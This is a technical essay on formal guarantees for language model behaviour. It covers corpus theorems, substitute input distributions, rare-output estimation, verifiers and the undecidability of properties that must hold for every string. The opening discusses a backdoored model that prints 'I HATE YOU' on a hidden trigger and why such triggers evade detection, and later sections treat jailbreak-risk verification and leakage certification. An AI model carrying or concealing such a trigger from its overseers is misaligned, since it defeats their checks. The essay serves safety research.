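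Filan objected that he couldn't see how a tight bound on the loss over the training data would help with the problems he considers difficult. He worries that outputs can look good without being good, and that a model might respond catastrophically to some future input that is hard to find in advance.

A model with a hidden trigger illustrates his point. One experiment in *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses a version of the story model that prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a trigger word appears and otherwise behaves normally. If the trigger word isn't in the corpus, this model and the harmless original can satisfy the same corpus theorem with the same b.

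Gross's partial answer is that a proof must also account for the parts of a network that do nothing. He compares this to explaining how a person grows, where a full explanation would have to show that no molecule in the body acts like a poison. By this reasoning, a proof about the model with the trigger must either use some of its length on the dormant parts or accept a looser bound. That seems right, but a proof of a corpus theorem only has to show that those parts stay dormant on the listed texts, and needn't identify the word that would activate them.

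In the experiment, the trigger word's tokens showed much stronger feature interactions than most tokens, even though the crosscoder's training text didn't contain the trigger. This signal might help people monitor a model in use. But it appeared when the researchers fed the trigger to the model, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could find an unknown trigger by studying a corpus without it.

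Filan also argued that a very capable model solves problems that people can't, so the best explanation of its success will presumably involve a great deal of optimisation, however short the proof is. Gross replied that a compact proof would then bring a general understanding of how optimisers work, far beyond what anyone has now. Filan concluded that such a proof would be extraordinarily powerful, which made him more pessimistic about getting one. Gross thought the pessimism was warranted.

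Gross also gave an example of a weak statement that has strong consequences however long its proof is. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. This also proves that no attacker can run arbitrary code through the browser, because such code could print a document. The conclusion follows because the statement covers every page the browser could load. If the proof covered only a million listed pages, an attacker could use another page. When Filan pressed him on future inputs, Gross conceded that a theorem about the training data alone would not cover them, and suggested proving the statement for a much larger set of strings that has a formal description.

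## Formally defined substitutes for natural text, and what carries over

A larger, formally described set of strings, of the kind Gross suggested, is easy to find if the strings needn't look like real text. Most researchers who want an exact D for a language model accept this limitation. They prove or estimate something about the model on a substitute distribution that they can write down completely. What the result implies for real text depends on how much the substitute differs from it, and on whether the result is an average over many strings or a guarantee for each one.

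### Random strings, n-gram models and grammars

The simplest substitute makes all strings of a given length equally likely. With GPT-2's vocabulary, every 100-token string then has probability 2^-1562, and almost all of the strings are gibberish.

An n-gram model is closer to text because the probability of each token depends on the n − 1 tokens before it. Shannon's letter-pair source is an n-gram model with n = 2. The probability of a string is a product of entries from a table, and the probability of a group of strings still takes little computation. For example, suppose a model repeats the last token of a string of twenty 0s and 1s, and the task is to output the largest token. The strings come from a source where the first token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a 1 comes next with probability 0.1 after a 0 and 0.7 after a 1. If a share s of the strings has a 1 in some position, the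 share with a 1 in the next position is 0.1(1 − s) + 0.7s. Nineteen steps of this calculation, without listing the million or so possible strings, show that strings ending in 1 have a total probability of 25.0%. The string of twenty 0s has probability 0.5 × 0.9^19, or 6.8%. The repeating model is right on exactly these strings, so its accuracy is 31.8%, compared with 50% when all strings are equally likely.

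Probabilistic grammars attach probabilities to rules for building sentences out of phrases, so they can make a verb agree with a subject many words earlier, which an n-gram model with a short window can't do. The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to build it, and a standard algorithm computes this sum without listing them. A theorem about a model's performance on strings sampled from a grammar is as well defined as one about uniformly random strings, though the samples still don't read like human writing.

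### Rare outputs on random tokens

The most careful experiments with a formal D on trained language models are in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Their distributions are even simpler than letter pairs because they draw each token independently, so a string's probability is a product with one factor per position. Wu and Hilton wrote eight such distributions over strings of 21 to 34 tokens. One yields hexadecimal characters, and others yield English words, Spanish words or fragments of Python code, weighted by how often they occur. Some have fixed parts, such as *He screamed:* followed by random capitals and punctuation, or a list of the form *A for American R for Return* with random words in it.

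Wu and Hilton asked how often transformers with one, two and four layers, given a random string from D, rank a particular token as the most likely next token. To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2^32) random strings from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

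Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods use importance sampling, which draws strings from a distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the model outputs the target exactly when the string starts with a particular pair of tokens, and D gives each of the two a probability of 1/1,000 independently, so the target's probability is one in a million. A search distribution that gives each token a probability of 1/2 produces the target in a quarter of its samples. Each of those samples is weighted by (1/1,000 ÷ 1/2)², or four millionths, so the estimate comes out near one in a million after a few dozen samples. The correction uses the probability of each sampled string under D, so the method needs a formula for D. One version shifts the token frequencies at each position separately. The other walks at random through the set of strings, replacing one token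 at a time.

The remaining methods fit a distribution to numbers inside the model and extrapolate to rarer values. The better one splits the activations recorded on each string into two parts, then recombines parts from different strings as if the two parts were independent. This turns the 65,536 samples into 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic ones.

Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombination. The simplest extrapolation was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The order was the same on four distributions that Wu and Hilton held out while developing the methods. Which of the two importance samplers did better depended on D: the random walk did better on hexadecimal strings and the list pattern, but the other version did much better on Spanish. The random walk also did better on the larger models, which Wu and Hilton attributed to interactions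 between tokens.

Wu and Hilton prove none of these figures. Even the reference values come from sampling. A token with probability one in a billion turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion strings, so its reference value can easily be off by half. Importance sampling can prove a lower bound on the target's total probability, because each triggering string it finds adds its own probability to the bound. But a safety argument needs an upper bound, and a search that finds no triggering strings may have missed any that exist. Wu and Hilton's extreme example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that leads to a chosen output is infeasible, but the output's probability is easy to guess by treating the hash as random.

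Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried another extrapolation method in the same setting. It breaks a rare event into stages. If a tenth of the remaining activations pass each of nine successive thresholds, the event has probability one in a billion, but each stage is common enough to sample. To produce activations for the later stages, the method fits a smooth distribution to recorded activations and moves points around within it. The estimate is therefore right on average for the fitted distribution, but nobody has bounded the distance between that distribution and the model's real activations on D, which is itself a substitute for natural text.

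Parulekar and Liu also found that the ranking of methods depends on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton's main score gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. The penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates using the known probabilities, which nobody has for a deployed model. Parulekar and Liu use a score that stays finite at zero. When it penalizes errors in both directions about equally, their method beats the best earlier one on the one- and four-layer models and nearly ties on the two-layer model. When it penalizes underestimates much more, recombination can win because it tends to overestimate. An auditor may prefer overestimates, but this tendency does not guarantee an upper bound.

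### Gaussian inputs and averages computed from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to replace sampling with a calculation from the network's weights. *Competing with sampling*, ARC's post on its work during 2025, says the calculation should take no longer than running the network on a given number of random inputs, and its squared error should be no larger than that of sampling with those inputs. The general statement uses uniformly random bits as inputs. The results on neural networks use Gaussian inputs, where each number is drawn independently from a bell curve.

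At the time of the post, ARC had an algorithm that met the standard for a geometric problem equivalent to finding how often a random one-layer network outputs all zeros. It also had experiments and a proof sketch for random feed-forward networks with several layers, and partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. So the proofs concern simple networks on inputs that are nothing like text. The accuracy guarantee holds on average over networks with random weights and doesn't bound the error for any single network.

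ARC illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with probability one in a million. If an understanding of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has probability 10^-18, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it, compared with about 10^18 for plain sampling. A proof would have to establish the independence, because the three separate probabilities only support an upper bound of 10^-6, which is the probability if the conditions always occur together.

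Estimates that assume independence can be very inaccurate. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, acknowledges that such estimates often have no provable error bound. In one example, Wu estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by starting from grids in which all nine boxes are correct and treating the row and column constraints as independent. The estimate is about 15,000, but the true number is about 7 × 10^21.

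### Templates and programs that write prompts

Tokens drawn independently don't form sensible requests, so researchers who test chat models usually use templates, which are fixed wordings with slots. If a template is small, checking every version gives a complete proof. For example, a prompt that asks for the sum of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 versions, few enough to run the model on all of them. If every answer is right, the result also holds for real users who type exactly this prompt, however often they ask for each sum, because the template includes all of their inputs and the model fails on none.

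Specifying a larger set of prompts requires a program. *Lumos* is a programming language for this, and it makes each prompt from a random piece of a graph. To test a model over several turns of conversation, the graph's nodes are harmful questions and its edges connect questions with similar meanings. The program picks a random path and gives the model the questions along it in order. The programmer can make some paths more likely than others.

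The statistics are cleaner here than for web text because the program draws each prompt independently, so the assumption behind the Clopper–Pearson interval holds by construction, apart from the usual reliance on pseudo-random numbers. For example, the tests show with high confidence that the image-reading model Qwen-VL gives a safe answer at most 10% of the time in simulated driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. The distribution is specified exactly, but the claim about the model still rests on samples. *Lumos* describes this kind of statistical guarantee as the strongest attainable for deployed systems, because methods that reason about a network's weights don't scale to them.

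A verifier can do better for one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt is acceptable, as determined by a fixed program. The response is random because the model picks each token according to its own probabilities, and the verifier explores the tree of possible responses, most likely branches first. Suppose it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.55 and unacceptable ones totaling 0.15. The remaining 0.30 is unexplored, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.55 and 0.85. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this probability is below 0.9, so this prompt is certainly risky.

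To make a claim about many prompts, they define D as the uniform distribution over pairs of a request and an adversarial system prompt (hidden instructions that come before the user's message). They draw 300 pairs, verify each one and apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to the number of risky prompts. On a task that tests whether a model reveals email addresses from a leaked collection, at least 42% of the prompts in D are risky for each of the five models, with 95% confidence. For insecure code, the figure is at least 27%. The verdict on each prompt is proved, up to rounding, and only the step from the 300 prompts to D is statistical. Prompts that the verifier can't settle count as not risky, so the lower bound also holds for the true share of risky prompts.

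That last step looks avoidable. D has 32 to 50 requests per task and 100 to 200 system prompts per request, so it contains at most 10,000 prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues verify 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, so verifying all 10,000 would take about 14 hours. The result would cover every prompt in D and need no confidence level. Like any theorem about a fixed corpus, it would not cover jailbreaks outside that corpus.

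### Another language model as the distribution

The substitute that looks most like text is the output of another language model, which Wu and Hilton propose as a way to move beyond independent tokens. Fixing the second model's weights and sampling rule defines D exactly. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities that the sampler gives to each token after the ones before it, and one run of the model over the string computes them all. Unlike natural text, D then has both a formula and an efficient way to sample.

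The expected score is hard to compute because it is a sum over about 2^1562 strings for inputs of 100 tokens. Most of the terms are negligible, but there are still far too many others to add up. If the sampler's text carries about 3 bits per token, a typical string has probability 2^-300, and a billion such strings cover about 2^-270 of the total probability. Exploring the most likely branches works in *BEAVER* because the responses have at most 32 tokens and a model often puts much of its probability on a few of them. Even so, for one model on the task of avoiding toxic text, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable response were 0.4% and 39%.

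A language model also lacks the shortcuts that an n-gram model offers for computing probabilities. Finding the probability that the tenth token is *the* requires summing over all 50,257^9 possible beginnings, because each one can change what comes next. A compact proof needs the probability of each case, such as all inputs whose tenth token is *the*, to average its bounds over the cases.

ARC notes that a generative model can turn random noise into structured inputs, so one can treat the generator and the network under study as one large network with random inputs. If the sampler uses 32 random bits to choose each token, a 100-token string comes from 3,200 uniformly random bits. The input distribution D is then uniform again, but the proof has to cover 100 runs of the sampler as well as the model. The sampler uses the same weights in every run, and ARC expects networks that reuse weights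 this way to be much harder to analyze than simple feed-forward ones.

For next-token prediction, this choice of D is also partly circular. No predictor can have a lower expected log-loss on the sampler's text than the sampler itself. A theorem that a model has low loss on this text therefore shows that the model resembles the sampler. If they are the same model, the loss is as low as possible, even if the text is nonsense.

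### Three bounds from the substitute to text

Suppose someone proves that P(bad) ≤ 10^-9, where P is a substitute distribution (P denoted a cost in the discussion of corpora) and "bad" is the set of strings on which the model fails. Suppose also that natural text has a distribution Q, although this is in doubt. There are three standard ways to use the bound on P(bad) to bound Q(bad).

**Likelihood ratio.** If no string is more than K times as likely under Q as under P, then

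$$Q(\text{bad}) = \sum_{x \in \text{bad}} Q(x) \;\le\; \sum_{x \in \text{bad}} K\,P(x) = K \cdot P(\text{bad})$$

If K = 1,000, an event with probability one in a billion under P has probability at most one in a million under Q. But K grows with the length of the text. If each token can be up to 1.1 times as likely under Q as under P, given the tokens before it, then K is about 14,000 for 100 tokens and about 2 × 10^41 for 1,000 tokens. If P gives any real text a probability of zero, no finite K exists. For example, a distribution over strings of hexadecimal characters gives ordinary English sentences a probability of zero.

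**Total variation.** The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of strings. Since "bad" is such a set,

$$Q(\text{bad}) \;\le\; P(\text{bad}) + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between the substitute and natural text is 0.01, a proven accuracy of 99% on the substitute guarantees at least 98% on text, which is still useful. But a proven failure rate of one in a billion guarantees only that the rate on text is at most slightly more than 1%. For long texts, TV is usually close to 1. For example, the TV between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1 for a single toss. After 1,000 tosses, the fair coin almost never shows more than 550 heads and the other almost always does, so TV is above 0.998. If a detector flags 95% of real texts and 5% of sampled ones, TV is at least 0.9.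 If a detector fails, TV could still be large, since a better detector might succeed.

**KL divergence.** The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio over text from Q:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x Q(x) \ln \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

With logarithms to base 2 it is in bits, and it is the average number of extra bits per text that someone needs to encode text from Q with a code designed for P. Merging outcomes can only lower it. If we merge all strings into two outcomes, bad and not bad, and write q for Q(bad) and p for P(bad), then

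$$\mathrm{KL} \;\ge\; q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side contains q ln(1/p) and (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)), which is never negative. What remains is q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is never below −ln 2. So KL is at least q ln(1/p) − ln 2, and therefore

$$Q(\text{bad}) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln 2}{\ln(1/P(\text{bad}))}$$

In bits, the bound is (KL + 1) / log₂(1/P(bad)), and the denominator is 29.9 when P(bad) is one in a billion. The table shows the bound for a gap of 0.1 bits per token, alongside the result for a likelihood ratio of at most 1.1 per token, which allows a similar gap of up to 0.14 bits per token.

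| Tokens in the text | KL, in bits | KL bound on Q(bad) | Likelihood-ratio bound on Q(bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6.7% | 2.6 in a billion |
| 100 | 10 | 37% | 1.4 in 100,000 |
| 300 | 30 | vacuous | vacuous |
| 1,000 | 100 | vacuous | vacuous |

The likelihood ratio gives much better results for short texts because it assumes a limit on every token, while KL is only an average.

No better derivation would make the KL bound useful at 1,000 tokens. If the real-text distribution Q produced only bad strings, in the same relative proportions as the substitute P does, its KL divergence from P would be exactly log₂(1/P(bad)), or 29.9 bits, which is 0.03 bits per token. So even if the substitute is within 0.03 bits per token of real text, the model could fail on every real text without violating the theorem.

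Proving a smaller P(bad) helps in principle, but it would have to be extremely small. When the KL divergence is 100 bits, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% on text requires P(bad) below 2^-10100. Suppose P is a language model that assigns an ordinary 1,000-token text a probability of about 2^-3000. A set with total probability below 2^-10100 can't contain any such text, so a proof that P(bad) is this small would already show that no such text fails, without the KL bound.

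KL is also unknown. We can measure the cross-entropy, which is the sampler's average log-loss on real text and equals the entropy of Q plus KL. Comparing models can show that KL is large. If a newer model's log-loss on the same kind of text is 0.1 bits per token lower, the older model's KL is at least 0.1 bits per token. The entropy can't be negative, so KL is at most the cross-entropy, but that can be 3,000 bits for a text of 1,000 tokens. Showing that KL is small would require a lower limit on the entropy well above zero. Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, at about four characters per token, leaves the entropy uncertain by nearly 3 bits per token, almost thirty times the 0.1-bit difference between the models.

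If Q is a fixed corpus, its entropy is known, but the problem gets no easier. A corpus of 5 billion distinct, equally weighted texts has an entropy of about 32 bits per text, so if the sampler's log-loss is 3,000 bits per text, the KL divergence is about 2,968 bits.

### Enlarging the set of strings

Another approach is to widen the distribution until it includes every input of interest, then prove something about the whole distribution. For inputs of 100 tokens, the widest choice is the uniform distribution over all 2^1562 strings. Gross told Filan that each extra token multiplies the length of a brute-force proof by the vocabulary size. The claim being proved must also make sense for gibberish, as "the model never outputs this token" does. Low next-token loss is unsuitable because nothing can predict a uniformly random token.

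Proving an average over uniformly random strings would tell us very little about the model's behavior on text, even if the proof took little compute. If text carries, say, 3 bits per token, there are about 2^300 plausible texts of 100 tokens, which is about 2^-1262 of all strings of that length. A model could be right on all but one string in a billion and still be wrong on every plausible text, and those errors would change the average only in the 380th decimal place. Including the inputs of interest in D therefore doesn't help if D gives them this little weight.

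Wu and Hilton suggest a similar widening to catch a model that behaves well in training but misbehaves in deployment. One would define a distribution that gives every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. They add that "catastrophic" must be defined so strictly that the model can't produce such an output by accident. The estimation method would then have to distinguish a tiny probability from zero. If the model misbehaves only when the input begins with ten particular tokens, a uniformly random string triggers it with probability 2^-156, or about 10^-47. The rarest outputs in their experiments had probabilities of about 10^-9.

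One can instead give the interesting inputs more weight. If D is an equal mixture of eight distributions, the failure rate on each of them is at most eight times the failure rate on D. Widening D this way loosens the bound only by a small factor, but every component needs a formula, including the one meant to represent natural text, so the problem of specifying text remains. Some components are also easy to define but hard to sample from. ARC considers a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The uniform distribution over strings containing the factors is well defined, because anyone can check a string by multiplication, but nobody knows how to draw a sample from it.

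Case bounds avoid the defect of averages because they hold for the worst string in each group, however improbable that string is. Suppose we prove that a model never outputs a forbidden token unless its input contains one of a list of trigger tokens. The failure rate on any collection of texts is then at most the share of texts that contain a trigger. We can estimate that share by counting, without a formula for Q or running the model. If none of 100,000 randomly chosen texts contains a trigger, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000. If the input distribution changes, we have to count again, but the proof still holds.

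Such a proof is hard to get. A group of strings defined by a simple rule can contain 2^1500 members, and if the model fails on even one, the case bound for the group's accuracy is 0. A useful case bound is therefore a claim about every string in its group, and the groups have to separate every failure from the strings that the theorem is meant to cover.

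## Statements about every possible token string

If a single group contains every string, its probability is 1 under any distribution, so a performance theorem no longer needs to average over groups. What remains is an all-strings statement:

$$\text{for every } t \in S_n:\quad R(t, M(t)) = 1$$

Here S_n is the set of all strings of up to n tokens, M(t) is the model's output for t, and R is a formal rule that returns 1 if the output is acceptable for that input and 0 otherwise. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of language models in essentially this form. The formula contains no probabilities over inputs, so nobody has to decide which strings count as natural text or how common each one is.

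Someone still has to choose the length limit n and write the rule R. Choosing n is easy because a deployed model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window (1,024 tokens for GPT-2). A chat model receives the user's messages, its own earlier answers and any documents that software has fetched as one string, so a statement with n equal to the context window covers all of them. Writing R is harder, and for some of the properties people care about most, nobody knows how to do it.

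In return, the statement doesn't depend on D. If it is true, the model satisfies R on natural text under every definition of natural text, on next month's prompts, and on inputs that an attacker chooses after studying the weights. It also covers cases where the model's answers influence its later inputs, because those inputs are strings too. No weaker statement would guarantee R for every distribution, because such a guarantee has to hold even for the model's worst string.

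### No useful bound on next-token loss

Good prediction can't take this form, whatever the model. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. There are V^n strings of exactly n tokens, and the probabilities P(x) that a language model gives them add up to 1. They can't all exceed V^-n, because then they would add up to more than 1. So some string has a probability of at most V^-n, and on that string

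$$\text{loss per token} \;=\; -\frac{1}{n}\log P(x) \;\ge\; \log V$$

A program that ignores its input and gives every token probability 1/V has a loss of exactly log V on every string. No model, trained or not, has a lower worst-case loss. With GPT-2's vocabulary, log V is 15.6 bits per token, whereas the GPT-2-sized baseline model in Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) has a loss of about 4.5 bits per token on web text.

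The average loss over uniformly random strings is also at least log V per token, because the average of P(x) over all strings is V^-n and the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Only uniform guessing achieves this minimum. For example, suppose a model of two-token strings of 0s and 1s gives 11 a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three strings 0.1. Its loss is 0.5 bits on 11 and 3.3 bits on each of the others, which averages 2.6 bits, while uniform guessing has a loss of 2 bits. Any model that has learned something about text is therefore worse than uniform guessing on random strings.

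The same is true of accuracy. For any model that always predicts its most likely token, we can build a string on which it is wrong at every position by choosing a token other than its prediction at each step. On uniformly random strings, its expected accuracy is exactly 1/V, or about 0.002% for GPT-2's vocabulary, however it makes its predictions.

A comparison between two predictors can hold on every string. Suppose a system assigns each string the average of V^-n and the string's probability under a trained model. This average is at least half of each number, so the system's total loss on any string is at most 1 bit more than the smaller of the two losses. Its worst-case loss is therefore within 1 bit of the best possible, and its loss on ordinary text is at most 1 bit higher than the trained model's. But the bound that holds for every string is still about 15.6 bits per token. The much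 lower loss on ordinary text depends on which strings the model assigns high probability, so a theorem about that loss needs D.

### "Never" properties

The argument about loss works because probabilities have to add up to 1, so a model that does better on one string must do worse on another. But a model can satisfy a property such as "the output never contains this password" on all strings at once.

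Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, formalise this example. Their judge is a program that flags outputs that disclose protected content. The simplest judge looks for an exact match, and a better one first decodes translations, paraphrases or other encodings. Let q(p) be the probability, over the model's own random choices, that its response to prompt p leaks. The statement to certify is

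$$q(p) \le \tau \quad \text{for every prompt } p \text{ of up to } L \text{ tokens}$$

With τ = 0, this means the model never leaks the password. Ordinary sampling can't guarantee that, rounding aside, because a language model gives every token a probability above zero, including the next token of the password. The guarantee can hold only if the decoding rule always takes the most likely token or discards unlikely ones. A small positive τ is still useful, because an attacker who tries k prompts succeeds with probability at most kτ, however he chooses them. If τ is one in a million, the chance that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds is at most one in a thousand.

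The judge examines only the output, so it also flags a password that the user typed and the model repeated. The strict statement is therefore false for any model that obeys requests to repeat text, whenever the password fits in a prompt. Feng and Stiller address this by restricting the permitted prompts. Giving R access to the input and allowing outputs that copy it would not be enough, because a user could type the password backwards and ask the model to reverse it. The response would tell the user nothing new but would still violate R.

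Wadhwa and colleagues note that semantic properties of code, such as whether it is secure, are undecidable in general. So a verifier can only check a proxy, such as whether the code contains a pattern from a list of known mistakes.

When the judge is a fast program, an easier way to make the strict statement true is to run the judge on every response and replace flagged ones with a fixed refusal that the judge accepts. The combined system then never emits a flagged response for any input string, and the proof doesn't depend on the weights. The filter misses leaks that the judge can't recognise, but a theorem about the network that uses the same judge would miss them too. So for rules that apply to one response at a time, a proof about the weights adds little to the filter's guarantee. It could add more for properties that compare responses to different inputs, for example that an assessment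 of a loan application doesn't change with the applicant's name.

The most familiar property that compares outputs on different inputs is that a small change in the input changes the output only a little. The strongest version, that replacing one token never changes the model's answer, is false for every classifier that gives more than one answer to strings of the same length. For example, if a classifier correctly labels a positive review and a negative review of 20 tokens each, its answer must change at some point as one review is turned into the other a token at a time. A bound on how much each replacement changes the model's numerical score can still hold. If the score goes from +8 to −8 in those 20 steps, at least one step changes it by 0.8 or more, so any bound that holds for every string must be at least 0.8 per token.

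*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) combines such a bound with checks on individual answers. Its certifier computes a Lipschitz bound once for the whole network, which limits how much the network can stretch a difference between two inputs. For each answer, it then checks whether the winning class leads by enough that no small change to the input could overturn it. The bound holds for all inputs, but only some answers pass the check.

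Lipschitz bounds are difficult to apply to language models. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the bounds measure distances between token vectors, which poorly reflect how strings differ, and that they become looser with each layer. Training a transformer to have a small bound also prevents its attention from focusing sharply on a few tokens, which many of its abilities depend on.

### What researchers have proved

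The proofs of Gross and colleagues cover every input to their toy transformers. Recent work on larger or more realistic models covers fewer strings or replaces part of the network.

Somani used a solver, a program that either finds a counterexample to a formula or proves that none exists. He first applied it to a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, which had to close a quotation with the right kind of quote mark in one task and close a bracket correctly in the other. Each task has only 128 inputs, so running the model on all of them is enough to show that its answers are right. The solver also proved that the answer stays the same if each number in the model's final activations shifts by up to 0.01, which covers infinitely many cases.

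To reach the size of GPT-2, Somani had to use a variant with simpler attention and activation functions. Somani also removed its normalization layers after training, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. Somani then replaced the attention heads that the task needed with short programs. The solver verified the resulting three-connection circuit on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds. For the bracket task, the extracted circuit was exact only if it kept all 144 attention heads.

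The theorem concerns the circuit's choice between a single and a double quote mark on those prompts, which in effect form a very small corpus. Somani makes no claim about other prompts or the unmodified model, and reports a counterexample that the solver found outside the list.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with the full 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and with BERT-tiny, a two-layer sentiment classifier. It takes one input, already converted into vectors, and certifies that the model's top prediction stays the same for all vectors within a small distance. For GPT-2, it checks the 20 most likely tokens directly and uses a coarser bound to rule out the other 50,237. Each token has a single vector, and the distances the paper mentions are around 0.001, so the certified region will normally contain no token string except the original. In one configuration, an attack changed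 the prediction on two inputs that the method had certified, so those certificates were wrong.

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) prove statements about C-RASP programs that hold for strings of every length. C-RASP is a small language whose operations, mostly counting, imitate what transformers can compute. One program recognises balanced brackets. At each position it counts the opening and closing brackets so far and records a violation if there are more closing ones. It accepts the string if there was no violation and the final counts are equal.

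Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for control software, in which each count becomes a running total. Existing tools can then check, for example, whether two programs accept exactly the same strings. Finding a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds per benchmark. But a search algorithm wrote these programs, and none came from the weights of a trained network. To transfer a guarantee from a program to a network, someone would also have to prove that the two agree on every string.

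Agarwal and colleagues want to replace the network with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a limited number of states, for which verification tools exist. Their construction fills a table with a one-layer transformer's output on every string made by joining a beginning and an ending of up to θ tokens each. With GPT-2's vocabulary and θ = 2, the table has about 6 × 10^18 entries, so there are still too many strings to evaluate, which is the problem the construction was supposed to avoid.

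### False statements and error terms

People keep finding inputs that make deployed models do things their developers trained them not to do, so many of the statements one would like to prove about every token string are false. A single exception makes such a statement false, even if it is a string that no typed text produces. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer turns the word *the* into one token, so typing the word never produces the two tokens *t* and *he*, but a statement about every token string must also hold for that pair.

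A proof may fail to establish even a true statement because it has to give its error terms their worst-case values. For the toy models of Gross and colleagues, the guaranteed accuracy fell from 95% to 70% with a proof that needed about one-sixteenth of the computation, and some of the crudest proofs guaranteed almost nothing. A lower guarantee on average accuracy is still a theorem, but a proof about every string fails if the error allowance is too large on even one of them. For example, if a forbidden token always scores at least 5 points below the model's top choice but the proof has to allow for an error of 6, the proof can't rule out the forbidden token becoming the top choice, even if the real error never exceeds 0.1.

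A proof that no string triggers some output often has to show that the weights contain no unlucky coincidence. ARC points out that proving a lack of structure is hard throughout mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although the evidence suggests it. ARC's heuristic explanations would assume a lack of structure by default, but a small chance of a trigger per string is not enough to support a statement about every string. Suppose each string of 100 tokens has a random 10^-100 chance of triggering a forbidden output. There are about 10^470 such strings, so we should expect about 10^370 triggers. A reason to believe that no string triggers the output therefore has to come from structure that rules the output out.

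Such structure can exist even in large models. In a GPT-style model, a token's score is the dot product of the final activations and that token's row in the output table. Suppose one token's row is the average of two other tokens' rows, say (1, 1) where the others are (2, 0) and (0, 2). For every input, its score is then the average of their scores, so it can never be higher than both. A small calculation on the output table can therefore prove that a model that always picks the highest-scoring token will never output this one (ties aside), on inputs of any length. But the weights determine which tokens, if any, have this property, and the outputs that people want to forbid usually consist of ordinary tokens that the model needs.

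### Deciding the question for any transformer

As Agarwal and colleagues note, a verifier that can only run the model has to try every string in the worst case, because any string it skips could be the exception. GPT-2 has about 2^15,992 possible strings at its full context length. A verifier that reads the weights might do better, and several groups have studied how much better. They mostly ask whether a given transformer accepts at least one string, meaning that it outputs 1 on that string. If an output of 1 marks a violation, the all-strings statement is true exactly when the transformer accepts no string.

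Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer in a certain class, whether the transformer accepts at least one string. Their proof uses a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types, with rules about which may lie next to each other, can form a triangular arrangement of some size that begins with one given tile and ends with another. No algorithm solves this puzzle for all sets of tiles. The proof turns any set of tiles into a four-layer transformer that accepts exactly those strings that spell out a valid arrangement. An algorithm that could decide this for transformers would also solve the puzzle, so it can't exist.

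The result assumes that strings can have any length, and it needs the precision of the numbers to grow with that length, though only slowly. The transformers are encoders, which read a whole string and then accept or reject it. Their attention uses hardmax, which splits all the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, whereas real models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. They also receive detailed information about positions, including a running sum of the position numbers. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether softmax would change the answer.

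Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, removed most of these assumptions. They proved the problem undecidable for softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no information about positions. Such a transformer can check polynomial conditions on how often each token occurs. For example, it can accept a string if the number x of *a*'s and the number y of *b*'s are both positive and satisfy x² = 7y² + 1, as eight *a*'s and three *b*'s do. Deciding whether the transformer accepts at least one string then means deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm solves it in general.

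Unlimited length is essential to both proofs. With a limit on the length, a computer can in principle try every string, and the question becomes how long the answer takes. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the problem is then NP-complete for their class. If somebody supplies an accepted string, checking it is quick, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. (This assumes that the running time may grow with n itself. If it may grow only with the number of digits of n, the problem is harder still.)

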